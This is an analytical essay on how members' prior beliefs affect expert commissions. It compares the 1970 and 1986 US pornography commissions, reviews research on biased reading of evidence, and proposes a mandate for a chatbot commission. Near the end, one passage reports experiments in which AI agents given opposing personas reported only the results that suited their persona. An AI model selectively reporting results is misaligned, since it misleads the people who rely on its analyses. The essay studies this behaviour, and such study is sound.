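Prior views had the most room to shape conclusions when members extended laboratory findings to behavior outside the laboratory, especially for degrading material. For that material, members drew on their "own insights and experiences" to conclude that people who come to believe in rape myths will commit more sexual violence. They added, correctly, that a shortage of evidence for a direct link to aggression is no reason to deny one, but it is no reason to assert one either.

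Finally, members judged harm on three tiers: social science, the "totality of the evidence", and moral, ethical and cultural harm. The tiers could have helped keep different claims apart, but in practice they made it very hard to clear anything. Non-violent, non-degrading material did well on the social science tier, but members then considered its moral effects and finished by stating that none of them thought the category harmless in every instance, a test hardly anything would pass.

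In *Meese Commission*, the psychologist Donald Mosher (1986) attacked the "totality of the evidence" in particular, calling it a "curious concept" that let members claim a causal connection the science did not support. Mosher had testified before the commission and published the testimony to show that members had heard the warning in advance. Mosher was therefore an interested party, but did not raise the objection in hindsight.

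### Critics and defenders

The commission's most awkward critics were researchers whose work it had cited. Linz and Donnerstein had run some of the central experiments, and with Steven Penrod they published two critiques in 1987. The three pointed out that all of the proposed changes to the law called for tighter restrictions on sexually explicit material. Their own experiments had pointed to violence as the problem, whether or not the sex was explicit. In the subtitle of *The Findings and Recommendations of the Attorney General's Commission on Pornography*, they asked fellow psychologists whether the psychological "facts" fit the "political fury".

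The commission had conceded much of this itself. Chapter 5 states that once sex and violence are clearly linked, making the sex more explicit adds little to the harm, while making the violence worse adds more. It also says that "slasher" films, which contain a great deal of violence and little explicit sex, probably do more damage than most of what adult shops sell. But members knew that obscenity law, which was designed for sex, could not reach most slasher films.

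Leighton and Brannigan (1990) came to a similar view of the research in *A Guide to the Social Science Evidence on the Effects of Pornography*, written for Canada's justice department. They reported that portrayals of violence against women "may be far more damaging" than explicit sex. They also noted that social scientists had struggled to measure degradation objectively, which is a serious problem for a finding that depends on such measurement.

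In *An Analysis of the Use of Public Opinion Data* (1986), Tom Smith, a survey researcher at the University of Chicago, checked a less contested part of the report and found that nearly every comparison over time relied on questions that differed. In 1970, 20% of adults said that in the past year they had seen or read a magazine they regarded as pornographic. In 1985, two-thirds said that they had ever read Playboy or Penthouse. The commission concluded that exposure had grown and called the comparison conservative. But "ever" covers far more time than the past year, and people in 1970 decided for themselves what counted as pornographic, which for some included Good Housekeeping and Reader's Digest.

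The commission also reported that the share of people who thought sexual material leads to rape rose from 49% to 73%. But the later question asked whether it leads "some people" to commit rape "or sexual violence", which is easier to agree with. Members did not test for statistical significance, although Ritter had criticised other researchers for the same omission.

Smith's check does not address the causal findings, and the mistakes did not all favour one side. Using equally mismatched questions, the commission reported that support for showing sexual films without restriction had risen from 4% to 20%, which did little to help the case for stricter laws. The mistakes seem to come more from haste than from bias, and a panel with one year and little money was likely to rush.

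Hudson defended the members' use of evidence by saying that if they had relied only on scientific data, all of their work would have been inconclusive. Dietz made the same argument at more length, saying that kings, parliaments and the framers of the US Constitution had all made policy without experiments, and that doctors use their best judgement when the science runs out. These are good reasons for a government to act before the evidence is complete, but not for stating a finding with more confidence than the evidence allows. An inconclusive finding would have been honest, and members could still have recommended tougher laws on the ground that the risk was not worth taking.

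### The charge of bias in 1970

Critics of the 1970 commission had made much the same accusations in reverse. The psychologist Victor Cline, whose critique appeared in the 1970 report, accused the staff of downplaying or omitting data that did not suit the majority. The political scientist Harry Clor thought libertarian ideology had shaped the work.

Cline's charge of concealment looks too strong. As Johnson shows, the staff did publish the uncomfortable correlations, including one between seeing more erotica and having intercourse earlier. They listed three possible explanations: erotica leads to sexual activity, sexually active people seek out erotica, or something else, such as a person's friends, encourages both. Because experiments found that a few weeks of exposure produced no lasting change in behaviour, the staff doubted that erotica was the cause. But a few weeks may be too short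 to reveal such an effect, and the inference supported the conclusion that most members preferred.

The 1970 commission also narrowed the idea of harm. Congress had asked about "antisocial" behaviour without defining it. The staff chose effects they could measure, such as sex offences, delinquency and changes in sexual and emotional responses, and set aside others, such as divorce. Hill and Link objected that pornography eroded public morality and respect for human worth, and that trying to prove a link to crime was impossible and unnecessary. Johnson replied that researchers can only study an effect if they know how they would recognise it. That is a sound rule for research, but it meant that the 1970 findings did not cover the harms that worried Hill most. The 1986 definition of harm had the opposite problem, because it included claims that nobody could test.

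The two commissions used the same comparison to support opposite conclusions. In 1970 the psychiatrists Morris Lipton and Edward Greenwood compared erotica with a new drug. They argued that regulators approve a drug that works and shows no acute toxicity, and that by this standard erotica deserved "a clean bill of health". In 1986 Dietz wrote that presuming pornography safe for children would be as imprudent as presuming an untested drug safe. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Lipton and Greenwood had experiments on adults in mind and nobody had run any on children. But each comparison decides who has to prove what, which leaves the evidence much less influence on the conclusion.

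Cline thought the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted change. The 1986 members agreed, and applied the rule to the law. They argued that after nearly two centuries of obscenity law, people who wanted to abolish it or add new kinds of regulation had to make the case for doing so. This rule protects whatever law already exists. The 1970 majority had started from the freedom of adults to choose what they read, which puts the burden on the censor.

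### Three other panels

Three other panels examined the same subject within a few years, and they help to separate the explanations.

Britain's Home Secretary appointed a committee on obscenity and film censorship in 1977, chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams. It reported in 1979, before most of the new experiments. Its members would not support banning anything unless its harm was proven beyond reasonable doubt, and they thought the evidence on sexual crime fell far short of that standard. They proposed leaving the written word alone and confining offensive pictures to shops that adults chose to enter. They would have banned only material whose making involved children or real injury. But some of the violent films they watched disturbed them so much that they relaxed their standard of proof for the cinema and recommended keeping film censorship as a precaution, while admitting that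 they had no conclusive evidence of harm.

Canada's Special Committee on Pornography and Prostitution, chaired by the lawyer Paul Fraser, reported in 1985. Its members were not willing to say, based on the research they had seen, that pornography was a significant cause of violent crime. They still recommended criminal penalties for violent and degrading pornography because they thought it undermined women's equality. Their findings were similar to those of the 1970 commission, but their recommendations resembled those of 1986, and they made the value judgement behind them explicit.

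The closest comparison is the workshop that US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop held in June 1986, a few weeks before the Attorney General's commission published its report. About 20 specialists reviewed the same literature and tried to agree on what it established. They agreed that children used to make pornography suffer lasting harm, and that prolonged use of pornography leads people to overestimate how common unusual sexual practices are. They agreed that pornography in which victims enjoy coercion makes viewers more accepting of coercion, and that this acceptance appears to be related to sexual aggression. They also agreed that violent pornography makes men more punitive towards women in short laboratory studies, but they did not say that it increases sexual violence outside the laboratory.

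The workshop is an imperfect control because it had a public health brief and no laws to propose, and because researchers are often reluctant to go beyond their data in front of colleagues. But its specialists had access to the same experiments in the same year, and they stopped just short of the step the commission took.

### What the comparison can show

The new experiments explain part of the difference between 1970 and 1986. They gave any panel, whatever its members thought, good reason to say something new about violent pornography, and the Surgeon General's specialists did so. But the experiments can't explain all of the difference, because the specialists and the Fraser committee also knew of this research, yet only the 1986 commission, of the five panels, concluded that pornography causes sexual violence in the world at large.

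The standard of proof explains most of the remaining difference, but it is hard to separate from the members' convictions. The charter did not set a standard, so members chose how to define harm, describe certainty and combine evidence. People who already thought pornography harmful had reason to prefer a flexible standard, just as people who disliked censorship had reason to ask for strong proof. The record does not show whether members chose the standard because it suited their views or because, with no money for research, they had little else to work with.

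A commission is captured if different evidence would hardly have changed its findings. By this test, the 1986 commission was only partly captured. Its view of violent material partly followed the experiments, and its members accepted an unwelcome result about ordinary pornography, but no experiment would have changed its claims about moral harm. The 1970 commission would probably have changed its finding on crime if its studies had come out differently, though perhaps not its belief that adults should choose for themselves.

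The two commissions differed in at least five ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Adding three more panels doesn't change that, because no statistical method could separate the causes with so few cases. The comparison can show where members' settled views were able to influence the work, and in 1986 that was mainly where members had set no rule for themselves.

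## What research shows about prior beliefs and expert judgement

Suppose two honest members of the chatbot commission start out 10% and 90% confident that chatbots harm teenagers. They will still disagree after reading the same weak study, because Bayes' rule multiplies both members' odds by the same amount. If the study's result is three times as likely when chatbots harm teenagers as when they do not, the sceptic's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, and the believer's go from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%.

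More studies close the gap slowly. A second independent study of the same strength takes the sceptic to 50%, a third to 75% and a fourth to 90%, which is where the other member started. Independence matters because four surveys that all rely on teenagers' memory of how long they spent chatting may share one flaw and so count for much less than four independent studies.

A commission member bends the evidence when the weight they give a study depends on whether they like the result. If two equally strong studies point in opposite directions, honest members end where they began. But a believer who counts only the study that agrees with them goes from 90% to 96% confidence, and a sceptic who does the same falls from 10% to under 4%.

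Members can also agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about the finding. If two members think harm is 60% likely, the one more worried about missing a real harm may want to report it while the other wants to wait. In a review of research on interpreting evidence, MacCoun (1998) calls it "skeptical processing" when people read the evidence without bias but reach different conclusions because of their starting probabilities or standards of proof. MacCoun considers this defensible, though not beyond dispute.

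It can be reasonable to distrust a study because of its result. If a thermometer shows 60°C in an ordinary kitchen, the thermometer is probably broken. Similarly, someone with good reason to think an effect is impossible can conclude that a study finding it is probably flawed. Observers will struggle to tell this reasoning from bias, which makes most of the experiments below harder to interpret.

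### Judging a study by its result

In the best-known experiment, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion, so that neither side always had the better method.

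On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that supported their view 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. MacCoun quotes two supporters who had read about studies that used the same method but had opposite results. One praised the "carefully selected group of states", and the other found "too many flaws in the picking of the states".

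The students also reported how each study had changed their minds, first after seeing only its result and again after reading about its methods and the objections to them. At first, both groups leaned towards whatever each study had found. After reading the details, supporters said that both studies had made them more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said that both had made them less favourable. Each side seems to have found grounds in the details for dismissing the study it disliked. This is a problem for expert commissions, because much of their work is reading such details.

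In a 1993 study of scientists, Jonathan Koehler posted an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, 38% and 30% of them replied. The versions differed in their results and in their quality, such as whether the judges knew which image the sender had seen. Both groups rated the experiment higher when its result matched their beliefs. This effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. With roughly 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replying, the comparison between the groups is weak, and a sceptic could defend some of the extra distrust with the thermometer argument.

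That defence doesn't work for Koehler's other experiment, which MacCoun also describes. Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues and then showed them studies. People preferred the studies that fitted the beliefs he had just given them, and the preference was greater among people with stronger beliefs.

Scientists also tend to favor results that match their own views when they review each other's work. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and found a strong bias against results that contradicted the reviewers' own outlook. The reviewers also agreed poorly with one another. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two similar experiments on political topics. In one, left-leaning psychologists rated a paper on student protesters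 more highly when it reported that the protesters had higher well-being than other students. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated the same design for a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups more highly when the study's conclusion suited left-liberal views.

Biased assimilation is well established among experts as well as students. MacCoun reports that it is robust in people with extreme views but hard to reproduce in people with moderate ones. In 1985 Lord and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they asked people to consider how they would have judged a study if it had come out the other way. Asking people to try to be unbiased did not eliminate it.

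Bruce Ritter's uneven treatment of the experiments in 1986 looks like biased assimilation. His objections to the unwelcome study were reasonable, but he applied them to only one side.

### Whether evidence drives people apart

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence makes opposing groups more extreme, because supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further towards it and opponents 1.7 points further away. If this held for commissions, giving members more research would make agreement less likely.

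MacCoun's review found strong support for biased assimilation but weak support for polarisation after people read mixed evidence. In several studies, this polarisation showed up only when people rated their own change of mind. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. It was just as common among people who had written or talked about the topic without reading any studies.

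Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that every student in the 1979 study read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group to show the evidence's effect. They repeated the experiment with nearly identical materials and online participants. The 118 people who saw one study on each side responded as the Stanford students had. They favoured the study that agreed with them by 2.2 to 4.1 points and, by their own reports, moved further apart.

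But this group was only one of six. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people (the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*) to read two reports for deterrence, two against, two inconclusive, or a mixture. Comparing the groups, they found that people on both sides moved towards the evidence. Reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against raised belief in it by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. In this pattern, called parallel updating, the two sides stay apart but move in the same direction, as the members in the Bayesian example do.

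Their views on capital punishment itself moved less evenly. The same change in evidence shifted supporters by about 0.7 points and opponents by about 0.2. Opponents had started close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to move down, though they could have moved up. People who oppose executions on moral grounds may be able to accept that executions deter murder without changing their minds about the policy. That would fit the distinction between findings and recommendations, and it suggests that a commission's members could come to agree on findings while remaining divided on recommendations.

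Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In a survey of 2,122 Americans held days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, charts about gun control had little effect on a combined measure of people's views. The clearest change was among supporters of stricter laws, whose support fell by seven or eight percentage points when they saw evidence against such laws. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of a rise who saw two videos in favour named a wage about 60 cents an hour higher than opponents who saw one video on each side. Supporters who saw two videos against a rise named a wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one on each side. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates pointed in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant.

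These are good reasons to stop worrying that evidence will backfire, but it is less clear that they fully apply to a commission. The participants were members of the public who answered privately, soon after seeing one or two items, and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. MacCoun suggests that wishes may distort judgement most when researchers have to reconsider positions they have publicly endorsed. Many candidates for a commission on chatbots have taken such public positions.

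### Many analysts, one dataset

A commission's staff will probably analyse data as well as read papers. Several research groups have given many teams the same data to test how much analysts' beliefs affect their results.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds than for lighter-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against darker-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the organisers asked analysts at several stages what they expected to find, but neither these expectations nor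 the analysts' expertise explained the differences in results.

The range overstates the disagreement. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) pooled the 29 results and put the odds at 1.24 times as high for darker-skinned players, with modest variation between analysts. It estimated that about two-thirds of analysts' estimates would fall between 1.09 and 1.41. Most analysts would agree that there is some bias but disagree about whether it is slight or considerable.

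In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. They asked the researchers about their attitudes to immigration and gave them survey data from 31 countries. Each team first reproduced a published result, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so getting published didn't depend on reaching a particular answer.

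The teams produced 1,253 usable estimates. Slightly more than half were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and judged the data unable to test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the variation in the estimates. The 107 most common choices of method accounted for 2.6% of it and team members' expertise and attitudes for at most 1.2%, leaving about 95% unexplained.

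The teams could also revise their work after seeing one another's results. None chose to, although some had to correct coding mistakes. This does not prove they were stubborn, since revising would have taken effort for little reward. Still, showing experts that others disagree does not seem to be enough to make them revisit their work.

Part of the spread in the teams' results came from the breadth of the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the data included six areas of policy and more than one measure of immigration. A team that studied support for public housing and a team that studied pensions could reach different results and both be right. A commission whose mandate asked about "harm" from chatbots without saying which harm would have the same problem.

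Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about researchers' attitudes. They sorted 71 teams by whether members wanted immigration laws relaxed or toughened. Of these, 31 were pro-immigration, nine were anti-immigration and 31 were in between. Among estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, they found that estimates from pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.085 standard deviations. That difference is small in absolute terms, but because most estimates were close to zero, it spans the 16th to the 63rd percentile of results.

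They argue that the earlier study missed this because it held the teams' choices of method constant. If convictions lead one team to measure immigration as the share of foreign-born residents and another to count yearly arrivals, comparing only teams that made the same choice hides the effect of conviction. Five such choices together accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Other participants, who saw the methods without the results, also gave both committed groups lower marks for quality than they gave the moderates.

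Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) disputed the result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that a coding error excluded four teams whose results contradicted the theory, and that the effect is no longer significant once those teams are included. A commentary, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains that these teams dropped out of the comparison because the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines left them alone in their categories. It adds that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and that the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that their conclusions stand. In their original paper, they had found a significant effect in 88%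 of 883 versions, using a looser threshold and combinations of their own choices.

The critics have the better case on the size of the effect. The raw averages for the two sides differ by only about 0.03, and the larger gap appears only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau justify that adjustment on the grounds that disciplines teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. But a result that depends on it, with nine teams on one side, is weak evidence of a substantial bias. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge the small number and call their evidence exploratory. Their argument about method is still sound. A commission that wants to know whether convictions affected an analysis has to examine how the analysts made their choices, rather than take those choices as given.

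Human analysts rarely leave a full record of what they tried and discarded. AI agents can, so researchers have begun to use them to study the process. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents instructed to take on opposing personas drifted apart over ten rounds of analysis as they explored different methods. They then widened the gap by choosing to report results that suited their persona. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically detectable effect of biased instructions on two coding agents. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 runs in 20 to 5 for one agent and from 3 to 4 for the other, but twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Experiments with agents told to play a part also can't show how strongly a person's real convictions would affect an analysis. They do suggest that a published analysis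 can hide bias both in the search for a method and in the choice of what to report.

### What to expect from fifteen members

The largest effect of prior beliefs occurs even when members weigh evidence without bias. Suppose five members of a 15-member commission start out thinking harm is 10% likely, five 50% and five 90%, and the commission reports harm if at least eight members think it more likely than not. One study that triples the odds of harm brings the middle five to 75%, and the finding passes by ten votes to five. A study of equal strength pointing the other way takes them to 25%, and the finding fails by the same margin, so the evidence determines the outcome.

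Suppose that eight members begin at 90% and seven at 10%. After one such study, the eight are at 96% if it supports the finding and 75% if it contradicts it, so the finding passes by eight votes to seven either way. Two contrary studies would leave them at 50%, and it would take a third to bring them below that. Every member has reasoned correctly, yet this commission meets the definition of capture for its first few studies. Discussion among like-minded members could make this worse.

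Biased reading of studies adds to this. People with firm views will probably rate welcome studies about two to four points higher than unwelcome ones, on a scale with a range of 16. That gap is enough to decide which studies a commission calls reliable when they are of similar quality, but probably not enough to make a very bad study seem reliable or a very good one unreliable. Members with moderate views will probably show a much smaller gap. MacCoun cites research on juries and other groups in which personal sentiment affected verdicts most when the evidence was ambiguous.

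Evidence so rarely strengthens the beliefs it contradicts that commission planners can ignore the possibility. Members who dislike a study will usually still move a little towards its findings, as Henry Hudson did in 1986 over ordinary pornography. Their policy preferences may move less than their beliefs about facts.

Results from original data analysis are likely to vary widely between teams, and current evidence suggests that analysts' convictions contribute little to that variation, or nothing measurable. A commission that relies on a single team could therefore get an unusual answer by chance, even if the team has no view on chatbots.

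None of these experiments tested AI specialists judging AI risks, but the arithmetic suggests their disagreements will last longest where they differ about what the evidence implies. On companion chatbots, large studies that follow teenagers for years could produce results strong enough to bring most members to agree. On loss of control, members may not even agree on how much more likely a given test result is if the danger is real. The same result may multiply one member's odds by ten and leave another's unchanged. Guess and Coppock note that people who follow Bayes' rule can even move in opposite directions if they differ about what a piece of evidence implies. More test results would not settle the question until members agreed on how to interpret them.

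## Writing the mandate: the question, the powers and the money

Whoever drafts the mandate can capture a commission before it has any members, because even members who weigh evidence fairly will give a biased answer to a biased question. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* advises legislators to write the statutes that create commissions with care, because most commissions are temporary and work to short deadlines. A standing commission has more time to recover from a badly drafted mandate, but it is also bound by it for longer.

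### The question

A panel asked whether a product causes harm can answer yes, no or "nobody knows yet", but a panel asked how to contain the product can only list measures. The second pornography commission's charter, issued in 1985, combined both kinds of question in one sentence. Small words can also bias a question. The 1967 statute, as Johnson quotes it, told the earlier commission to study "the causal relationship" between obscene material and antisocial behaviour, a phrase that presumes there is one. The commission's members ignored that presumption, but a drafter shouldn't rely on members to do so.

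A mandate's nouns and adjectives can also prejudge the question. The 1986 members noticed that calling something pornography already condemns it, so they tried to use the word sparingly. In a mandate on chatbots, "addictive" would likewise condemn the product in advance, while "wellness companion" would endorse it.

The wording of the question matters more when the evidence is weak. If the 15 members are asked whether research has shown that companion chatbots are safe for teenagers, they will have to say no, and they may also have to say no if asked whether research has shown that chatbots harm teenagers. Both answers would be true, but they would produce very different headlines. Asking how much chatbots change a particular outcome avoids this problem, because the answer is an estimate with a range.

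Suppose a minister's office proposes that the commission "examine the dangers that AI companions pose to children and recommend measures to protect them". A neutral version would be:

> Among people under 18, how much does regular use of chatbots for companionship over six months or more, compared with little or no such use, change loneliness, sleep, time spent with other people, and rates of depression and self-harm?

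The question follows a pattern epidemiologists use, naming a population, an exposure, a comparison and outcomes. The population is everyone under 18, though the commission should report separately on younger and older children if the data allow. The exposure is defined by how they use a chatbot, whatever its maker calls it, so that the commission covers teenagers who treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend. Each outcome can improve or worsen, so a commission could report that chatbots eased loneliness and worsened sleep.

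The comparison is the easiest part to forget. Suppose that 6% of teenagers who use companion chatbots develop depression in a year, against 5% of similar teenagers who don't and 6% of similar teenagers who spend the same hours on social media. Chatbots then add one case per hundred users compared with non-use, but none compared with social media. Members could argue for months over whether chatbots are harmful without noticing that they had different comparisons in mind. The mandate should set one main comparison and allow others as extras.

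The government can test a draft question by checking whether a commission that found no effect, or a benefit, could answer it in full. It could also publish the draft for comment before naming any members, and ask a researcher who expects harm and one who doesn't whether they would accept the question.

There is a case for keeping the question narrow. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama explains that panels with narrow mandates led to more reform because their members found it easier to agree and to campaign for their proposals.

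But a narrow mandate can also protect the person who writes it. In 2004, after investigators failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President George W. Bush created a commission on intelligence about such weapons. Democratic leaders objected that its mandate left out how the White House had handled the intelligence. The commission made 74 proposals, and several led to substantial changes, including a new national security branch at the FBI, but it could not answer the question that most threatened the president. A chatbot mandate limited to products sold as companions would similarly leave out the companies with the most teenage users. The statute should therefore let the commission add its own questions and prevent the government from withdrawing any question during a review.

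### Findings and recommendations

The next choice is whether the body that decides how harmful chatbots are should also say what to do about them. The classic treatment is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Congress requested the study after critics attacked the government's methods of estimating risk in disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde.

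The council's committee distinguished two activities. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe what exposure to a hazard does to people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses and picks one, taking economic, social and political concerns into account. The committee divided assessment into four steps, which translate fairly easily to chatbots:

- Hazard identification: do companion chatbots cause depression in teenagers at all?
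- Dose-response assessment: how does the risk change with hours of use?
- Exposure assessment: how many teenagers use them, and how much?
- Risk characterisation: how many extra cases does that imply, and how uncertain is the number?

The 1983 committee rejected putting assessment and policy choice in separate organisations, although people often cite its report as an argument for doing so. Its members thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which separation would not fix. They expected separation to make assessors less responsive to regulators who needed answers on time, and when they compared existing agencies they found no clear advantage for any structure. Instead, they asked agencies to document the distinction by writing up each assessment before choosing a policy, and to have independent scientists review the important assessments.

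The committee conceded that values get into the assessment despite any separation. Where the data run out, assessors have to choose how to extrapolate, for example by picking a mathematical model to estimate the effect of a low dose from experiments with high ones. Science often can't settle which model is right, and a cautious assessor will choose one that errs towards finding danger. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". The chatbot commission would face many of them, such as whether a four-week trial tells us about two years of use, or whether results from 19-year-olds apply to 13-year-olds. Someone who worries most about missing a real harm will answer yes more readily when the study found harm.

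This objection is correct, but the separation is still useful. Choosing how to extrapolate from 19-year-olds involves a much smaller value judgement than choosing whether to ban a product, and members can make it before they know which way it will shift the result. The committee recommended that agencies write down such choices in advance, as guidelines for every case, while leaving room for unusual evidence.

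Separation has fewer drawbacks for a commission than for the regulators the committee had in mind, because a commission has no deadlines for ruling on particular products. It also matters more for a standing commission than for a temporary one, because members who recommend a ban in their first report will find it awkward to announce in their third that the harm is tiny. If they had only estimated the harm, revising the number would be routine.

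The better mandate would confine the commission to findings and leave recommendations to a ministry or a parliamentary committee. To keep the work useful, the ministry could ask the commission to estimate the effects of particular policies, such as an age limit of 16 or a cap on daily use, without ranking them. A single body can do both jobs, as Canada's Fraser committee did when it made findings and recommendations while keeping its value judgements visible. But that committee reported only once and never had to revisit its own advice.

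A commission that proposes nothing may get less attention, because it gives politicians nothing simple to adopt. Members with strong views about policy may also try to push those views into the findings when they have no other outlet.

### Standing or temporary

How effective commissions appear depends partly on how you count. Thomas Wolanin examined 99 presidential commissions from the Truman through Nixon administrations. According to Hagenstein's *Commissions and Public Land Policies* (1977), Wolanin found that presidents supported important recommendations from 68% of them, and that the government implemented important recommendations from 58%. (Tama puts the second figure at roughly half.) Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence agencies, was much more pessimistic. She reviewed 12 commissions and task forces that examined US intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 11 September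 2001 attacks. Most reached essentially the same conclusions, and the government did little about them.

These results conflict less than they seem. Wolanin asked whether a commission had any major success, while Zegart asked what became of its proposals. If a commission made 20 proposals and one important one was adopted, Wolanin would count the commission as a success and Zegart would count 19 of the proposals as failures. The two studies also cover different periods and subjects.

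Another explanation, from Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), is that panels formed after a disaster or scandal often bring about change, while those formed in calmer times usually don't. Most of Zegart's panels belong to the second group. Tama describes a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, which warned in January 2001 that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman drafted a bill from the commission's main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security followed in 2002.

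All of this research concerns temporary bodies. Tama's definition excludes any panel with more than four years to report, so anyone drafting a mandate for a permanent one has to extrapolate. The research also measures whether commissions were influential, not whether they were right. Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, point out that Tama counts a commission as a success if it led to a new law or policy, whether or not the policy did any good.

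With those limits, the evidence on timing favours a standing commission. Tama found that panels created by Congress had less influence than those created by the executive, partly because Congress took so long to set them up and appoint members that the chance for reform could pass. A permanent body goes through that delay once. For chatbots, the crisis would probably be a teenager's death that dominates the news for a month. A government that appointed its experts during that month would be under pressure to choose people who had already condemned the companies. With a standing commission, it would already have a recent report by people it had chosen in a calmer period.

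Permanence also helps a commission retain what it has learned. In 1879 a US commission on public lands proposed classifying them into types such as arable, mineral and timber, but made little effort to say how. A second commission, appointed in 1903, again called for classification. Another, which reported in 1970, found it easier to recommend criteria than to specify them, according to Hagenstein, who had worked on its senior staff. Congress shares the blame, since it disregarded nearly everything the 1903 commission proposed, but a body that had existed throughout could hardly have kept starting over. Follow-up is a related weakness. *Better Followup System Needed on Recommendations by Study Commissions*, a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, found that expensive studies had gone to waste largely because the executive branch had no effective system for following them up.

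A standing commission can also publicly revise its findings, which a temporary one can't. The mandate should require members to re-examine every finding on a fixed schedule, say every three years, and to explain what new evidence they considered even if the finding stays the same. The fixed schedule prevents ministers from controlling when the commission reports. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, treats appointing expert panels during a crisis as a way for governments to manage blame, and one they avoid when the risks of giving experts authority seem to outweigh the benefits.

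There are also serious arguments against permanence. Staff and members whose jobs depend on chatbots being a problem have a reason to keep finding one, or at least to keep concluding that more research is needed. A company or campaign group also has more opportunities to influence a permanent body, because it can try to sway each vacancy for decades, whereas it has only one chance to influence the membership of a two-year panel. Independence also weakens democratic control. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that presidents could lose the ability to manage the executive branch if the agencies that last longest are also the ones most immune from their direction. That worry is smaller for a body that only publishes findings, which is another reason to withhold the power to recommend or regulate.

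A standing commission seems right for a product that changes every few months, provided the statute limits its life. The commission could expire after ten years unless the legislature renews it following an outside review. The law could also let the commission close a question. If two successive reports put the effect of chatbots below a size that the members had named in advance as too small to matter, the commission would stop commissioning studies on that question and only watch for surprises. Staff would be less tempted to keep a question open if closing it did not shrink the budget.

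### Money and staff

A commission's budget can determine its findings without anyone intending it to. In the earlier example, chatbots raise the yearly rate of depression from 5% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 8,000 users and 8,000 non-users. With 1,000 in each group, it would detect the difference only about one time in six. A commission that could afford only the smaller study would probably report that it had found no significant effect, and the companies would quote that report. A lack of money can also make a commission more likely to find harm, as it did in 1986, when members with no research budget had to rely on testimony and their own judgement.

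The mandate should let the commission order its own studies and give it a budget that covers at least one full cycle of reports. A study that follows teenagers for three years is risky for a body that has to request funding every year. The commission should also be able to pay several independent teams to analyse the same data, since a single team can produce an unusual answer by chance.

Annual funding also gives politicians an easy way to punish a commission. In 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt appointed commissions on conservation and on country life without any appropriation from Congress. When he asked for $50,000 for the first, Congress refused and tried to stop him from appointing more commissions. It also turned down $24,000 for the second to digest the material it had already collected.

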